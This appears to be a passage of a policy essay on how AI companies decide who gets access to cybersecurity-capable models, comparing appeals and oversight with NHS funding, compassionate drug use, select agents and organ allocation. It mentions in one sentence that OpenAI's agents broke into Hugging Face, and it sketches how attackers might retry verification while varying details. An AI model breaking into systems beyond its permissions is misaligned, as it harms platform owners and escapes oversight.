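A doctor can make an individual funding request for a patient they consider exceptional. NHS England's *Commissioning policy* (2023) defines such a patient as "a person to whom the general rule should not apply". If a policy already exists, the doctor must show that the patient differs clinically from others with the same condition and will probably benefit more because of that difference. The treatment must also be likely to work and be a good use of money.

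This is a hard test to pass. A patient who gets side effects from long-term steroids is not exceptional, because everyone on high doses gets them. A patient who cannot take the usual drug because of diabetes is not exceptional either, because about 7% of adults have diabetes. NHS England assumes that whoever wrote the policy already knew about such patients. It also ignores occupation and family circumstances, because considering them would mean judging who is worthy, as the Seattle committee did. It warns doctors not to use a request for one patient as a way to "have another look" at the general rule. If other patients would benefit in the same way, the doctor has to propose a new policy for the whole group.

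After a refusal, the patient's side can ask for a review of how the panel reached its decision, as a flowchart from NHS England (2017) shows. From April 2013 to November 2016, NHS England's screening group made 3,424 decisions and its panel made 1,210, according to *NHS*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Mowat, 2017). NHS England approved 713 requests in that period, equal to about 59% of the panel's decisions and a fifth of the screening group's.

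Local bodies handle most requests, and their results can look very different. In the second half of 2022, Cheshire and Merseyside approved 7 requests and refused 218, according to Department of Health and Social Care figures. The local panel may have been harsh, or doctors there may have sent in many hopeless requests. These figures are hard to compare with those from other areas because there is no central database, as Smyth (2026) told Parliament in *Medical Treatments*.

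People who are refused can sometimes get access another way. SPS's *Are high cost drug funding mechanisms fit for purpose?* summarises a study of 230 funding requests from one hospital. NHS England refused 71% of those it received, mainly because the patient was not exceptional. Half of all the refused patients still got the treatment through other funding, usually the hospital's own budget. A poorer hospital might not have been able to pay for them.

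An exceptions process can also exist without giving anyone a real chance of qualifying, as the Swindon health trust's did for Herceptin in 2005. Ann Marie Rogers was one of about 20 women a year in the area who stood to benefit from the drug. Her specialist thought all of them should have it, so could not call her case exceptional.

The trust refused her on 7 December, and an appeal panel considered her case on 20 December. The panel placed her in "a grey area between unexceptional and exceptional", partly because of her poor prognosis, and sent the case to the trust's board. The board turned her down the next day, reasoning that several eligible women would have a poor prognosis, so hers did not set her apart.

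The Court of Appeal recounted in *R (on the application of Rogers) v Swindon NHS Primary Care Trust* (2006) that the trust's lawyer was later asked in court for an example of someone who would qualify. He suggested a woman whose child had a life-limiting condition. The judges could not see why that should matter when the trust had money for every eligible woman and the women's medical needs were the same. They added that the trust could lawfully have made such a choice if it had pleaded a tight budget.

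The judges did not object to leaving "exceptional" undefined, since an authority cannot foresee every case. But the authority must have some possible exceptional cases in mind, because otherwise it is refusing everybody while claiming to make exceptions. Swindon failed this test, so its policy was irrational and unlawful. The court quashed the refusal and told the trust to write a lawful policy and decide again, but did not order it to pay for the drug.

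Rogers had two internal hearings in two days. Neither could help her, because both were limited to whether she was different from the other women, and the fault lay in the policy that applied to them all. The court said it would have had no reason to criticise the decision about her if the policy had been lawful. An appeal system that reviews only individual cases will keep upholding decisions made under a bad rule.

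English public law does not bind OpenAI, but the test is still a good one for exceptions to OpenAI's rule against individuals in Daybreak Red. OpenAI should be able to describe at least one individual who would qualify. It might have in mind a lone maintainer of widely used code who needs to test an exploit before releasing a fix. If so, and if OpenAI published that example, similar people would know they can apply and others would know not to. If forty maintainers fit the description, OpenAI should change the rule for all of them, as NHS England would.

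### When an appeal is worth the risk

A company might accept all this for cancer drugs but still object to appeals against security decisions, because they give attackers a second chance. Whether that risk is too great depends on what share of the refused applicants are honest, and when attackers are rare, nearly all refused applicants are.

Take some invented numbers. Of 10,000 applicants, 10 are malicious. Screening catches 90% of the malicious ones and wrongly refuses 5% of the rest. An appeal then reverses 80% of the wrongful refusals and 10% of the correct ones. On average:

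| | Honest | Malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 9,990 | 10 |
| Refused by screening | 499.5 | 9 |
| Restored on appeal | 399.6 | 0.9 |
| With access in the end | 9,890.1 | 1.9 |

The screen is good by most standards, but under 2% of the roughly 509 people it refuses are malicious. The appeal gives access to about 400 honest users and about one more attacker.

That sounds like a bargain, but the appeal also nearly doubles the number of attackers with access, from 1 to 1.9. The earlier comparison of *B*, the benefit of good use, with *H*, the added harm of misuse, can settle whether this is acceptable. The appeal is worth having when

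399.6*B* > 0.9*H*, which is the same as *H*/*B* < 444.

An allocator that considers a wrongful approval 99 times as bad as a wrongful refusal should therefore offer this appeal. One that considers it 999 times as bad, as it might for a model that can attack power grids, should make the appeal more accurate before offering it. If the appeal still restored 80% of the honest applicants but reversed fewer than about 4.4% of the correct refusals, it would be worth offering even at 999. Reviewers might achieve that by calling an applicant's employer or checking a company register directly. The company could also lower *H* by watching restored users more closely for a few months or giving them a weaker tier.

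The result also depends on who appeals. Suppose all nine refused attackers appeal but only half of the honest applicants do. Appeals then restore access for about 200 honest users and, as before, an average of 0.9 attackers, so they are worth having only when *H*/*B* is below 222. A long form or a fee could therefore make appeals more dangerous relative to their benefit, because a volunteer is more likely to give up than a salaried spy.

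Repeated applications are riskier than one careful appeal. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 10% chance of passing each one would have a 65% chance of getting in within ten. They won't be fully independent, since the same forged document should fail the same check, but an attacker can change one detail at a time and learn from the results. Honest applicants gain least from reapplying when the fault is systematic. For example, someone whose national business register is missing from the reviewer's database will fail every time until a person investigates.

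These calculations leave out third parties, who rarely know enough to appeal against a wrongful approval. A company can partly make up for this by letting anyone report suspected misuse and reopening an approval when a report is credible.

### Refusals and removals at OpenAI and Anthropic

In August 2026 OpenAI told applicants that Daybreak verification "does not support retries or appeals". Its support staff could not override a result or give more details about it. By November applicants could try again if the verification system offered another attempt, but support staff still could not override or explain the decision. Enterprises may apply through OpenAI's staff and can ask an account team about access problems, while individuals mostly have to use the automated system.

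It is sensible to keep support staff from overriding a security check, because criminals regularly talk their way past help desks and would target any employee who could approve anybody. That risk is a reason to send disputes to a trained reviewer with access to the evidence, rather than to offer no appeal at all.

*"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, describes a refusal that the applicant could not appeal. The writer claimed to be a security researcher at a large company and said Anthropic had approved them at once for its own programme. OpenAI's outside contractor confirmed the researcher's identity, but OpenAI's system still returned a message that the researcher could not be verified or the account was ineligible. The message advised contacting support about possible mistakes, but support replied that there were no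 retries or appeals. A colleague on the same team reportedly gained access after several tries on different devices.

The researcher suspected a bug, perhaps caused by applying first as an organisation. That is plausible, but the forum post gives only the researcher's account, and OpenAI may have had a reason it did not disclose. The exchange does show that neither the researcher nor the support staff could tell whether the cause was a bug or a judgement. An honest applicant in that position does not know what to correct, and OpenAI loses its easiest way of finding faults in its system.

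OpenAI did find one fault, which cost some individuals their Blue access. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), another forum thread, a user described losing access after more than a month, with no warning or email. Support confirmed that a technical problem was responsible and advised applying again. The new application failed, and support then said it could not restore the earlier approval or change the new result. Two other users reported similar losses.

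These accounts don't establish whether OpenAI reached the wrong result. The fault may have approved people who never qualified, in which case the second refusal was correct. But OpenAI had accepted responsibility for the error, and it left the users to bear the consequences without finding out whether they had qualified. It would have been better to have a person check each affected user's account before removing it, unless there was some sign of danger. OpenAI can give notice, as it did when it told individuals in advance that they would need hardware security keys and later gave existing users until 1 October to get them.

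The seven-day wait before reapplying to Anthropic is more generous than OpenAI's August policy, and it suits someone who has since earned a certificate or who applied from the wrong account. It works less well for someone whose first application was sound, because nobody has to examine why it failed and the rules do not guarantee a different reviewer. Small errors can also cause long delays, because applicants cannot edit or cancel an application once they submit it. Anthropic currently misses its target times, but even if it met them, a firm that uploaded the wrong report for Red Team Access could wait two weeks for a refusal, one week to reapply and two more weeks for an answer.

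Anthropic offers more recourse when the problem is the identity check. Users get several attempts and can then ask for help through a form, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*. If Anthropic bans a user's whole account, the user can submit an appeal form, and the Safeguards team will investigate. Anthropic therefore already has staff who review disputed decisions, but its rules for the Cyber Verification Program do not extend that appeal to people who are refused a tier or lose one.

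Anthropic can remove users at its sole discretion only when it sees a violation of its policies. On paper, this rules out removing a customer for criticising the company. But Anthropic alone judges whether a violation occurred, and it may never have seen the written permission that distinguishes an honest tester from a criminal.

Removing access needs a different procedure from refusing it. The user may have built defences around the model, so losing it suddenly can do more harm than never having had it. But the company also has a record of what the user did, which is much better evidence than an application form. It can suspend a suspected attacker at once, identify the activity that caused concern, and ask for an explanation within days. When the problem is only an expired certificate, it can set a deadline before removing access.

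Courts sometimes let people receive a benefit while they wait for a decision. In *Cooke, R (on the application of) v Bristol North NHS Primary Care*, a case about a policy similar to Swindon's, the judge had ordered Herceptin for the patient before deciding her claim. At worst, the trust would have paid for a drug it did not owe her. But interim access to a hacking model could cause the attack that the suspension was meant to prevent. An AI company could instead restore a lower tier of access during an appeal, much as Anthropic gives some applicants a lower tier while it considers them for a higher one.

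### The right of review for dangerous pathogens

US law already gives people a right of review if the government denies them access to select agents. These are pathogens and toxins that could seriously threaten public health or agriculture, such as the Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax. Under the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002, a person may work with them only after an FBI background check and approval from the responsible department.

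The law bars some people outright, including anyone convicted of a serious crime and most nationals of countries that the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism, unless they are permanent residents. Officials may also refuse people whom the authorities reasonably suspect of involvement in terrorism or of working for a foreign power.

Under the regulations, a scientist who is refused approval or loses it has 180 days to appeal in writing to the Department of Health and Human Services, setting out the facts. If the department upholds its decision, the scientist can go to court. Officials can rely on secret evidence during the department's review, which creates the same difficulty as the no-fly list.

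This right works well for correcting mistakes. If the FBI has matched a microbiologist to somebody else's criminal record, fingerprints can prove the error. The review offers little to someone who has a conviction, however old, because the law does not let the department make exceptions, and only Congress can change the list of barred groups. The department that made the decision also considers the appeal.

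An AI company would find such a review harder to run, because it would have to reassess a judgement about "risk considerations" rather than check a record of conviction, and because far more people want a cybersecurity model than want to handle anthrax. A scientist refused by the government also has a stronger claim to a review than a firm refused by Anthropic, since the scientist is shut out of every laboratory that works with select agents, while the firm can still try OpenAI.

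The difference is smaller at Anthropic's highest tier, because the US government takes part in the reviews. A firm that fails there may reasonably wonder whether officials would object to it elsewhere too. A scientist refused access to anthrax has a legal right to have the government review the decision, but Anthropic's published rules only let the firm reapply.

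## Who should make the decisions

A firm that reapplies to Anthropic after a refusal is asking the same company to reconsider. Anthropic also wrote the rules, and its income depends partly on who gets access. A government or a panel of experts would not have that financial interest, but would have other interests and weaknesses.

### What allocators stand to gain

AI companies sell their own security products. Customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can have Mythos 5 scan their code, so a security vendor that applies for direct access may be asking a competitor for the means to build a rival scanner. Anthropic might have a sound safety reason to refuse, but the refusal would also protect its sales, and the vendor couldn't tell which reason decided it. Favouritism is just as hard to disprove. Google, one of the first Glasswing partners, owns a stake in Anthropic, but it also maintains the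 Chrome browser and the Android operating system, so an allocator with no such tie would very likely have chosen it too.

Governments may favor their allies when deciding who gets access. The Center for American Progress imagines officials secretly giving the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, trusted partner status before an election. It also imagines a president holding back one company's model while approving one from a rival that his family has invested in. It has no evidence that either has happened, but the government withholds the partners' names, so outsiders cannot rule out such favoritism.

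Security agencies have a less partisan conflict of interest. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the voluntary framework covers. The agency protects American systems but also breaks into foreign ones, and it can no longer use a flaw that a defender has repaired. It therefore has a reason to want some defenders to wait for access.

Companies also have reasons to go along with officials. RUSI points out that early access for the US government can help a developer win public contracts. Without a common standard, each developer negotiates alone, and one already in a dispute with the government has little power to refuse. A list of users that a company and a government agree on may therefore reflect the interests of both.

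An expert panel could be free of these pressures and still make bad decisions. Many of the people who can judge a team of professional hackers work for firms that compete with the applicants. If the organisers exclude them all, the remaining members may not understand the applications. The panel also sees only what the company sends it, and no voter or applicant chose its members.

### A drug company that asked outsiders

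Drug companies have faced a similar problem for decades. Patients who have run out of approved treatments and cannot join a clinical trial may ask for a drug that is still experimental, which is called compassionate use. Under most current laws, the company can refuse without giving a reason and can distribute the drug as it likes, according to *An analysis of common ethical justifications for compassionate use programs*. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must also agree, but the company's answer usually settles the matter. *Novel system to get dying patients an experimental cancer drug raises hopes* (Weintraub, 2016) reported that the FDA had approved 99% of requests since 2010.

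In 2014 the biotech firm Chimerix refused an antiviral drug to Josh Hardy, a seriously ill boy, because it wanted to keep its supply for a trial. His family campaigned on social media, and within days the firm set up a small trial with Josh as the first patient. Chimerix's chief executive, Kenneth Moch, received death threats and lost his job. Moch later said in *Fairer way to distribute last-ditch drugs gets real-world trial* (Nature News, 2016) that a 37-year-old man who smoked and kicked his dog would not have had the same support.

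Johnson & Johnson did not want to decide this way. Its Janssen unit was developing daratumumab, a promising drug for the bone marrow cancer multiple myeloma, and did not have enough for everyone who asked. In May 2015 the company turned to Arthur Caplan, a medical ethicist at New York University, who set up the Compassionate Use Advisory Committee (CompAC).

The committee had ten members from several countries, including doctors, ethicists and patient representatives. The patient representatives had no connection with multiple myeloma, so none spoke for a group that wanted the drug. Independent specialists in the disease answered questions but did not vote. NYU Langone Health's *Section of Medical Ethics Compassionate Use Advisory Committee* states that Caplan and the deputy chair were unpaid and had no vote either. Johnson & Johnson paid the university to organise and staff the committee,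 and paid some members.

Each week three members, one from each of the three backgrounds, voted on the requests. They knew a patient's age and medical history and whether the patient had dependants, but not the patient's name, sex, race or country. Remembering the Seattle committee, they refused to consider jobs or marriages. To prevent lobbying, the organisers kept the voters' identities secret until the day before a meeting. The committee promised an answer within five working days, and the chairs could give one within 24 hours in an emergency.

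Janssen kept the power to make the final decision. Fortune's *J&J brings in ethicists to judge on requests for experimental drugs* (2015) reported that the company had to give the committee its reasons if it disagreed, but did not plan to publish the committee's recommendations. The ethicist Craig Klugman suspected that the committee might give the company "another way to say no". In *Cost of Compassionate Use is Simply Too High*, Klugman called CompAC a "noble attempt" but noted that Johnson & Johnson could ignore the advice it was paying for.

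Janssen did not use the committee in that way. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, found that CompAC recommended 60 of the 76 requests it reviewed between July and December 2015, and that Janssen approved all 60. Johnson & Johnson's *What is the Compassionate Use Advisory Committee (CompAC)?* gives figures for the full 19 months of the pilot:

| Stage | Requests |
|---|---|
| Received by Janssen | 324 |
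| Screened out because the risks outweighed the benefits or the balance was unknown | 62 |
| Screened out because the patient could use a trial, another programme or an approved treatment | 56 |
| Screened out for other reasons, such as incomplete data | 26 |
| Reviewed by CompAC | 180 |
| Recommended by CompAC | 163 |
| Approved by Janssen | 165 |

For the two extra approvals, the committee had probably voted no but said it would change its mind if it got certain information. Janssen then obtained the information and supplied the drug.

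The committee mattered most while the drug was scarce. CompAC recommended 79% of the requests it reviewed in its first six months and 103 of the 104 it reviewed afterwards, assuming GAO and Johnson & Johnson counted requests in the same way. US regulators approved the drug in November 2015, and supplies for compassionate use improved soon after.

Janssen's own staff also made most of the refusals, screening out 144 of the 159 rejected requests before the committee saw them. The staff used criteria fixed in advance, and the 56 patients they sent elsewhere may have got treatment. But if they wrongly judged a patient too sick for the drug, no independent committee member saw the request. An AI company could likewise send its "difficult" cases to a respected panel while its own staff or software refused most applicants. The panel should therefore also see a random sample of those refusals.

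The committee's information had two other gaps. Most requests came from a small number of doctors, which suggested that many eligible patients never applied. And the only information Janssen could give the committee about how patients had fared was the number of requests for further supplies. An AI company can learn more about results because it has records of how people use its model.

### Why few companies copied CompAC

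Caplan hoped in 2016 that other companies would adopt the approach. In 2025, *A Pioneering Industry-Academia Collaboration Celebrates 10 Years*, by MacCracken, Kearns and Caplan, reported that Johnson & Johnson had extended it to its other experimental drugs and that organisations "far beyond" the company had copied it. The only one it names is a non-profit foundation that advises drug companies. MacCracken works for Johnson & Johnson, and Kearns and Caplan work for the university, so all three have an interest in presenting the committee as a success, although an outside firm also judged that the pilot had met its goals.

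Johnson & Johnson has taken back much of the work. Its staff now review ordinary requests, while CompAC advises on unusual ones and reviews the company's criteria for each new drug before requests arrive. This uses a few experts' time sensibly, but the company again decides which individual cases the committee sees.

A lack of resources is one likely reason others held back. MacCracken and colleagues acknowledge that the model needs money, staff and leaders willing to "withstand ethics scrutiny". A small company with one drug may have none of these, and Moch thought the approach might not suit every drug or company. Companies also fear that if a dying patient does badly on a drug, regulators may delay its approval. An outside committee that approves more requests adds to that fear.

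Nothing forces a reluctant company to try, either. Weintraub cites a survey in which only 19% of 100 drug companies had published their policies on compassionate use. Clinical Trials Arena later found that about 56% of publicly traded companies and 24% of private ones appeared to comply fully with US rules on making such policies visible. Companies that do not even publish a policy are unlikely to let outsiders apply it.

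AI companies have similar reasons to hesitate, though Anthropic and OpenAI can more easily afford a panel than a small drug company can. The number of requests is a harder problem. CompAC reviewed fewer than ten a month on average, while OpenAI had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces for Daybreak by September. A panel that worked ten times as fast as CompAC would still need 21 months to review that many.

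Blinding would also have to change. CompAC could ignore a patient's identity because it didn't affect whether the drug would work, but an AI allocator needs to know who an applicant is. Company staff could confirm the applicant's identity, then remove the name and any sign that the applicant was a customer, investor or rival. The panel would still see the evidence about security, skill and planned work. A few applicants, such as the maintainer of a famous program, would still be easy to recognise.

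One ethicist asked Weintraub whether a patient like the physicist Stephen Hawking should have had priority for the good of humanity, and Caplan thought not. With AI access, however, an applicant's usefulness to others is a large part of the case for approval, so the panel would need to know about it.

### NICE's lay members and Citizens Council

NICE leaves advice on each treatment to committees of people who mostly work in the health service or universities, and lay members take part on the same terms. For several years it also asked a separate group of ordinary people about the values that should guide every committee.

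*NICE and Fair?* recounts that NICE set up its Citizens Council in 2002 because it thought that it and its committees had "no particular legitimacy to determine the social values" of the people the health service serves. The council's members were meant to represent the public, and they discussed general moral questions instead of judging particular drugs. Their conclusions helped NICE write 13 principles, which it published in 2005. As an example of the council's work, Atkinson and Sheard's *NICE* cites valuing people's lives equally regardless of age.

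NICE's Citizens Council only gave advice. iDSI's *The NICE Citizens Council* (2016) explains that NICE's board assessed each of the council's reports and decided how to use the findings. In 2006 most members wanted NICE to recognise a rule of rescue in exceptional cases, but the board did not adopt one. Even if the board was right, it settled a question that NICE had put to the public because NICE lacked the authority to settle such questions itself.

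The council last met in 2015. *Public values and plurality in health priority setting* treats its disappearance as part of a wider retreat, in which NICE also reduced the importance of its published social values. NICE gave a more practical explanation in a contract notice, describing the council's successor, NICE Listens, as serving a similar function in "a more flexible format" that it could fit to different topics and timescales. Both accounts may be true, since a body that meets only when NICE wants its opinion is easier to organise and to do without.

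NICE now recruits new members of the public for each topic and pays an outside contractor to run the discussions. It consulted 28 people about health inequalities in 2021 and 56 about its choice of topics in 2023. In 2025, 23 people discussed how much extra weight to give severe illness, but NICE was already applying such weights by then. New participants are less likely to absorb the institution's way of thinking, although they are also not there to notice if it later ignores their advice.

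A citizens' council would be well suited to judge how many wrongful refusals of access to AI are as bad as one wrongful approval, since security experts have no special authority on that question. Members could hear from a hospital that had suffered an attack and a researcher who had been refused a tool, then suggest a range for each tier. They would not need to see secret evidence or applicants' names. The allocator should have to publish the council's ranges and explain any departure from them.

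Lay members of the panel that decides cases would have a different role. They could ask how a mistaken approval would affect hospital patients or a town's water supply, because these third parties are unlikely to be represented. The panel should include several lay members, in keeping with Gibson and colleagues' empowerment condition.

### COVAX and the limits of an international panel

Unlike CompAC and NICE, COVAX had to divide resources between governments. The World Health Organization (WHO), CEPI and the vaccine alliance Gavi set it up in 2020 to buy COVID-19 vaccines and share them among countries. Staff from WHO and Gavi proposed how many doses each country should get in each round. An Independent Allocation of Vaccines Group of 12 experts then validated the proposal or asked for changes.

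At first COVAX aimed to give countries doses in proportion to their populations until each had enough for 20% of its people. This rule was simple and hard for a powerful government to manipulate, but it ignored vaccines that countries got elsewhere. In June 2021 COVAX sent about half a million doses to Britain, which had paid to take part and had already given most adults a first dose. That autumn COVAX changed its method to favour countries where few people had been vaccinated.

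The group's validation could make the division of available doses fairer, but the group had no control over supply. Rich countries had bought much of the early production directly from manufacturers. In March 2021 India restricted exports during a surge in infections, which cut off COVAX's largest supplier, the Serum Institute. Some donors also chose which countries would receive their donations. COVAX had hoped to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021, but delivered its billionth only in January 2022.

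An international panel for AI would have the same weakness. It might agree that a company should offer 300 places to hospitals in 30 countries, but could not force the company to offer them. The US government could cancel the places overnight, as it cut off foreign users in June 2026. Countries with enough money or influence would keep making separate deals.

Mistakes would also do more harm. A vaccine sent to the wrong country usually protects somebody, but a hacking model sent to the wrong agency may help it attack its neighbours. The panel would therefore have to judge security as well as fairness, but governments would not want to share intelligence with a body that included experts from rival states. The panel could more safely recommend how many places each region should get and leave the vetting to others.

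### Four possible arrangements

Health care does not provide a single model to copy, but its experience makes it easier to compare the four main options:

| Who decides | Speed | Expertise | Independence | Access to secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company alone | Days or weeks | Knows the model best | Low | Has usage records but little intelligence |
| Company with an outside panel | Days for a small number of cases | Good if specialists advise it | Moderate, but the company can limit what it sees | Depends on the company |
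| Public agency | Probably slower, unless well staffed | Depends partly on developers | Independent of companies but open to political pressure | Best |
| International body | Probably slowest | Depends on staff lent by others | Not controlled by one government | Worst |

The best argument for leaving the decision to companies is that they can act immediately. Anthropic admitted its first Glasswing partners without waiting for a law or a new institution. Competition also offers some protection, since a firm refused by Anthropic can apply to OpenAI. That protection disappears if both refuse the same kind of applicant, as they do when they keep individuals out of their higher tiers.

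In a plan for federal law published in June 2026, OpenAI argued that governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately determine the rules. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reviews the plan line by line. Under the plan, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing unit, would evaluate advanced models before release, but it could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the center missed its deadline. Eight days after OpenAI published its plan, Anthropic proposed a stronger system, modelled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests.

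Both plans mainly concern whether a developer may release a model, rather than who may use it. Khan suggests that because there are only about five leading developers, the government might test models faster and more independently than a new market of private assessors. An agency that vetted users would not have this advantage, because it would face thousands of applicants.

Khan also argues that the center lacks the access, methods and staff to work without the developers' help, and that under OpenAI's plan it would develop its measurements with the companies it measures. A public agency could therefore still depend on the companies it was meant to check. It would have better access to intelligence, but Khan warns that officials would need clearances and data-sharing arrangements that do not yet exist in usable form.

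The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a model, but wants Congress to add disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. RUSI contrasts the secret American threshold with the European Union's AI Act, which gives the EU's AI Office published legal powers to demand information and evaluate models. On both views, an agency's authority depends on public rules as well as on being part of a government. An agency that chose users by secret criteria would have a better claim to authority than Anthropic, but its decisions would be just as hard for refused applicants to check.

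The independent certification body that Toh and Jain prefer comes closest to an outside access board. RUSI's proposal for industry-wide benchmarks and processes is compatible with it. One board for several companies would be cheaper than a panel for each, and harder for any one company to dismiss. But if the companies also shared its decisions, one mistaken refusal could shut an applicant out everywhere. Each company should therefore review the applicant's evidence afresh, even if they all use the same criteria.

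The case for an international body is that neither an American company nor an American agency answers to the people abroad who share the risk. That is a good reason to give other countries a say in the criteria for access and the number of places, but a weaker reason to have the body vet individual applicants, because it would be slow and have the least information.

These strengths suggest dividing the work. Company staff can handle routine applications, because no other body could do so quickly enough. An outside panel can hear appeals and unusual cases and review the criteria, as CompAC now does. A public agency has to take part where the decision depends on intelligence. It should record its advice separately, so that neither the company nor the government can blame the other for its own choice.

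The panel could find a serious problem by reviewing a random sample of cases. If 5% of a company's refusals were wrongful, a random sample of 60 refusals would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of including at least one wrongful refusal. Reviewing a sample of approvals would protect third parties, who cannot appeal. Dangerous approvals are rarer, however, and a random sample could easily miss them, so the panel should also review approvals that the company's monitors have flagged. The panel would need the right to publish its findings and to choose the cases itself, because otherwise the company could show it only the decisions that were easy to defend.

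## Enforcing the procedure on those who run it

Anthropic's software automatically cuts off an organisation that exceeds its user limit, but nobody outside the company can make Anthropic explain a refusal. Daniels and Sabin's enforcement condition addresses that gap because it binds whoever allocates access. Monitoring users for misuse may be necessary, but it does not meet this condition.

An allocator might keep to a fair procedure for several reasons:

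- It has bound itself by publishing rules, and breaking them would embarrass it.
- It has promised the procedure in a contract that customers can enforce.
- An auditor checks its decisions and publishes the results.
- A statute imposes duties, and a regulator can fine it for neglecting them.
- A court can order it to decide again.

A judge can enforce the procedure only if there is a contract, a statute or a constitutional right to apply. Applicants also need to be told why they were refused, because otherwise they will rarely know whether anybody broke a rule.

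### A duty to pay, and a fund that avoided the rules

Since January 2002, health bodies in England have had a legal duty to pay for treatments that NICE recommends in its technology appraisals, normally within three months. NICE's clinical guidelines carry no such duty. One of them recommends three full cycles of IVF for eligible women under 40. In 2017 the campaign group Fertility Fairness found that only 12% of local health bodies offered all three, half the share in 2013. The lack of a legal duty probably doesn't fully explain why so few followed the guideline, because IVF may also be easier to cut than a cancer drug.

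The duty also changes what a patient has to prove. Ann Marie Rogers had to show that Swindon's whole policy on Herceptin was irrational. NICE recommended the drug for early breast cancer in August 2006, four months after she won, and an eligible woman could then point to the recommendation instead. But local bodies have to find the money, and nobody applies NICE's tests to the services they cut to do so.

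Ministers bypassed NICE by paying for cancer drugs with separate money. At the 2010 election the Conservative Party promised to pay for cancer drugs that the health service would not otherwise fund, and the Cancer Drugs Fund did so from 2011 to 2016. In 2014–15 it spent £416 million against a budget of £280 million. In a 2017 study in *Annals of Oncology*, Aggarwal and colleagues put the total cost at £1.27 billion, including interim payments from late 2010. They found that trials had shown a statistically significant gain in survival for only 18 of the 47 drug uses on the fund's list in January 2015, with a median gain of 3.1 months.

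The fund paid for drugs for about 100,000 patients, at roughly £12,700 per patient. At £30,000 per QALY, the top of NICE's usual range at the time, each patient would have needed to gain about five months in full health to justify that spending. The comparison is rough because some drugs also improve quality of life, and the median isn't weighted by how many patients took each drug. The fund could not determine whether the benefits justified the cost because it had not collected usable data on how its patients fared.

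England's original Cancer Drugs Fund paid for drugs that NICE had not recommended. In July 2016 a new fund replaced it, with NICE deciding which drugs could enter. The new fund pays for promising drugs for a limited time while companies gather better evidence. An AI company's executives could bypass its procedure, as the original fund bypassed NICE, by approving favoured organisations outside the published tiers. An auditor who looked only at applications from the online portal would miss these approvals, so an audit should start from the list of everyone who has access.

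### Skipped patients on the transplant list

Under US rules for allocating organs, a national computer system ranks the patients for each organ, but the non-profit organ procurement organisations that recover organs and offer them to hospitals began to ignore the ranking. The *New York Times* reported in February 2025 that they skipped patients in nearly 20% of transplants from dead donors in 2024, up from about 3% in 2020. Many recipients were less sick than the people ahead of them or had waited less time, and white, Asian and college-educated patients benefited disproportionately. Over five years, more than 1,200 people died after the organisations skipped them when they were near the top of a list, though some would have died anyway.

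The organisations had a defensible reason for some of the skipping. Organs deteriorate by the hour, and surgeons may turn down a poor kidney dozens of times, so offering it directly to a willing hospital can save it from going to waste. But the number of wasted organs rose as skipping became more common. A committee of the transplant network reviewed departures from the list and rarely took serious action. A reviewer who looks at one case at a time can accept each as an emergency and miss how often the list is being skipped.

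In February 2025 federal officials told the US organ transplant network to draw up a plan to stop patients on the waiting list from being improperly skipped. In January 2026 Medicare's administrators proposed tougher standards for organ procurement organisations, which cannot operate without Medicare's certification. The threat of closure gives an organisation a much stronger reason to follow the list than a letter from a committee does.

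AI companies also need to handle emergencies out of turn. If attackers are already inside a hospital's network, its security team should not have to wait two weeks for Red Team Access. The company could publish the monthly share of approvals that bypass the queue, so that an unexplained rise from 3% to 20% would be visible within a year.

### The lung lawsuit

Patients have sometimes enforced the transplant rules themselves. In November 2017 Miriam Holman, a 21-year-old in a New York hospital who needed new lungs, sued the federal health department. The transplant network offered lungs first to patients in the donor's local area, so a less urgent patient in New Jersey could come before a dying one across the river in Manhattan. Federal regulations said that allocation should not depend on where patients live, except as needed to meet other requirements, such as avoiding wasted organs.

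The lawsuit prompted an emergency review, and within a week the network had replaced the local areas nationwide with a circle of 250 nautical miles around the donor's hospital. Holman's lawyers did not need a final judgment, because the network could not easily defend the old boundaries under the government's own regulations.

The change came without the usual public consultation, and surgeons in St Louis later reported that lungs were travelling farther and costing more to obtain. Lawsuits can also demand opposite changes to the same rule. After liver patients brought a similar case, the network adopted a wider distribution area for livers too. Hospitals that expected to lose organs then sued, and a court halted the new rule days after it took effect in May 2019. The rule took effect again in February 2020.

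### What AI companies have promised

A security firm that Anthropic refuses has no regulation like Holman's to cite. Anthropic's and OpenAI's own rules leave them wide discretion over access. A customer can sue for breach of contract only if the company promised something, and third parties harmed by a careless approval have no contract. A vendor that suspects Anthropic of shutting out a competitor could turn to competition law, but American courts rarely order a company to deal with a rival.

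A public promise has some legal weight. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can act against deceptive claims, so a company that advertised independent appeals and didn't provide them would take a risk. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients, advises companies to "think carefully before making voluntary commitments" and to check them against what they tell Congress and regulators. This advice is sensible, but it shows a weakness of self-binding, which is that a company's lawyers will want it to promise less if officials take its promises more seriously.

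Companies often set the terms of audits as well. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the incident. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) calls this the sole external investigation. The researchers had to keep to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

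An audit of access decisions should be easier to arrange because it relies more on the applicants' files than on the model's inner workings. Experiments in which Goyal and colleagues trained auditing programs to estimate how differently 1,650 small classifiers treated two groups give this some support. Extra queries and computing power helped more than a deeper look inside the classifiers. In another test, where a dishonest developer could report the answer to a different query instead of the real one, inside access was decisive. Classifiers are a poor substitute for a team of human reviewers, but an AI company could also give an auditor false records. The auditor should therefore ask some applicants directly what they submitted and what answer they got, then compare their replies with the company's files.

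### What AI statutes require

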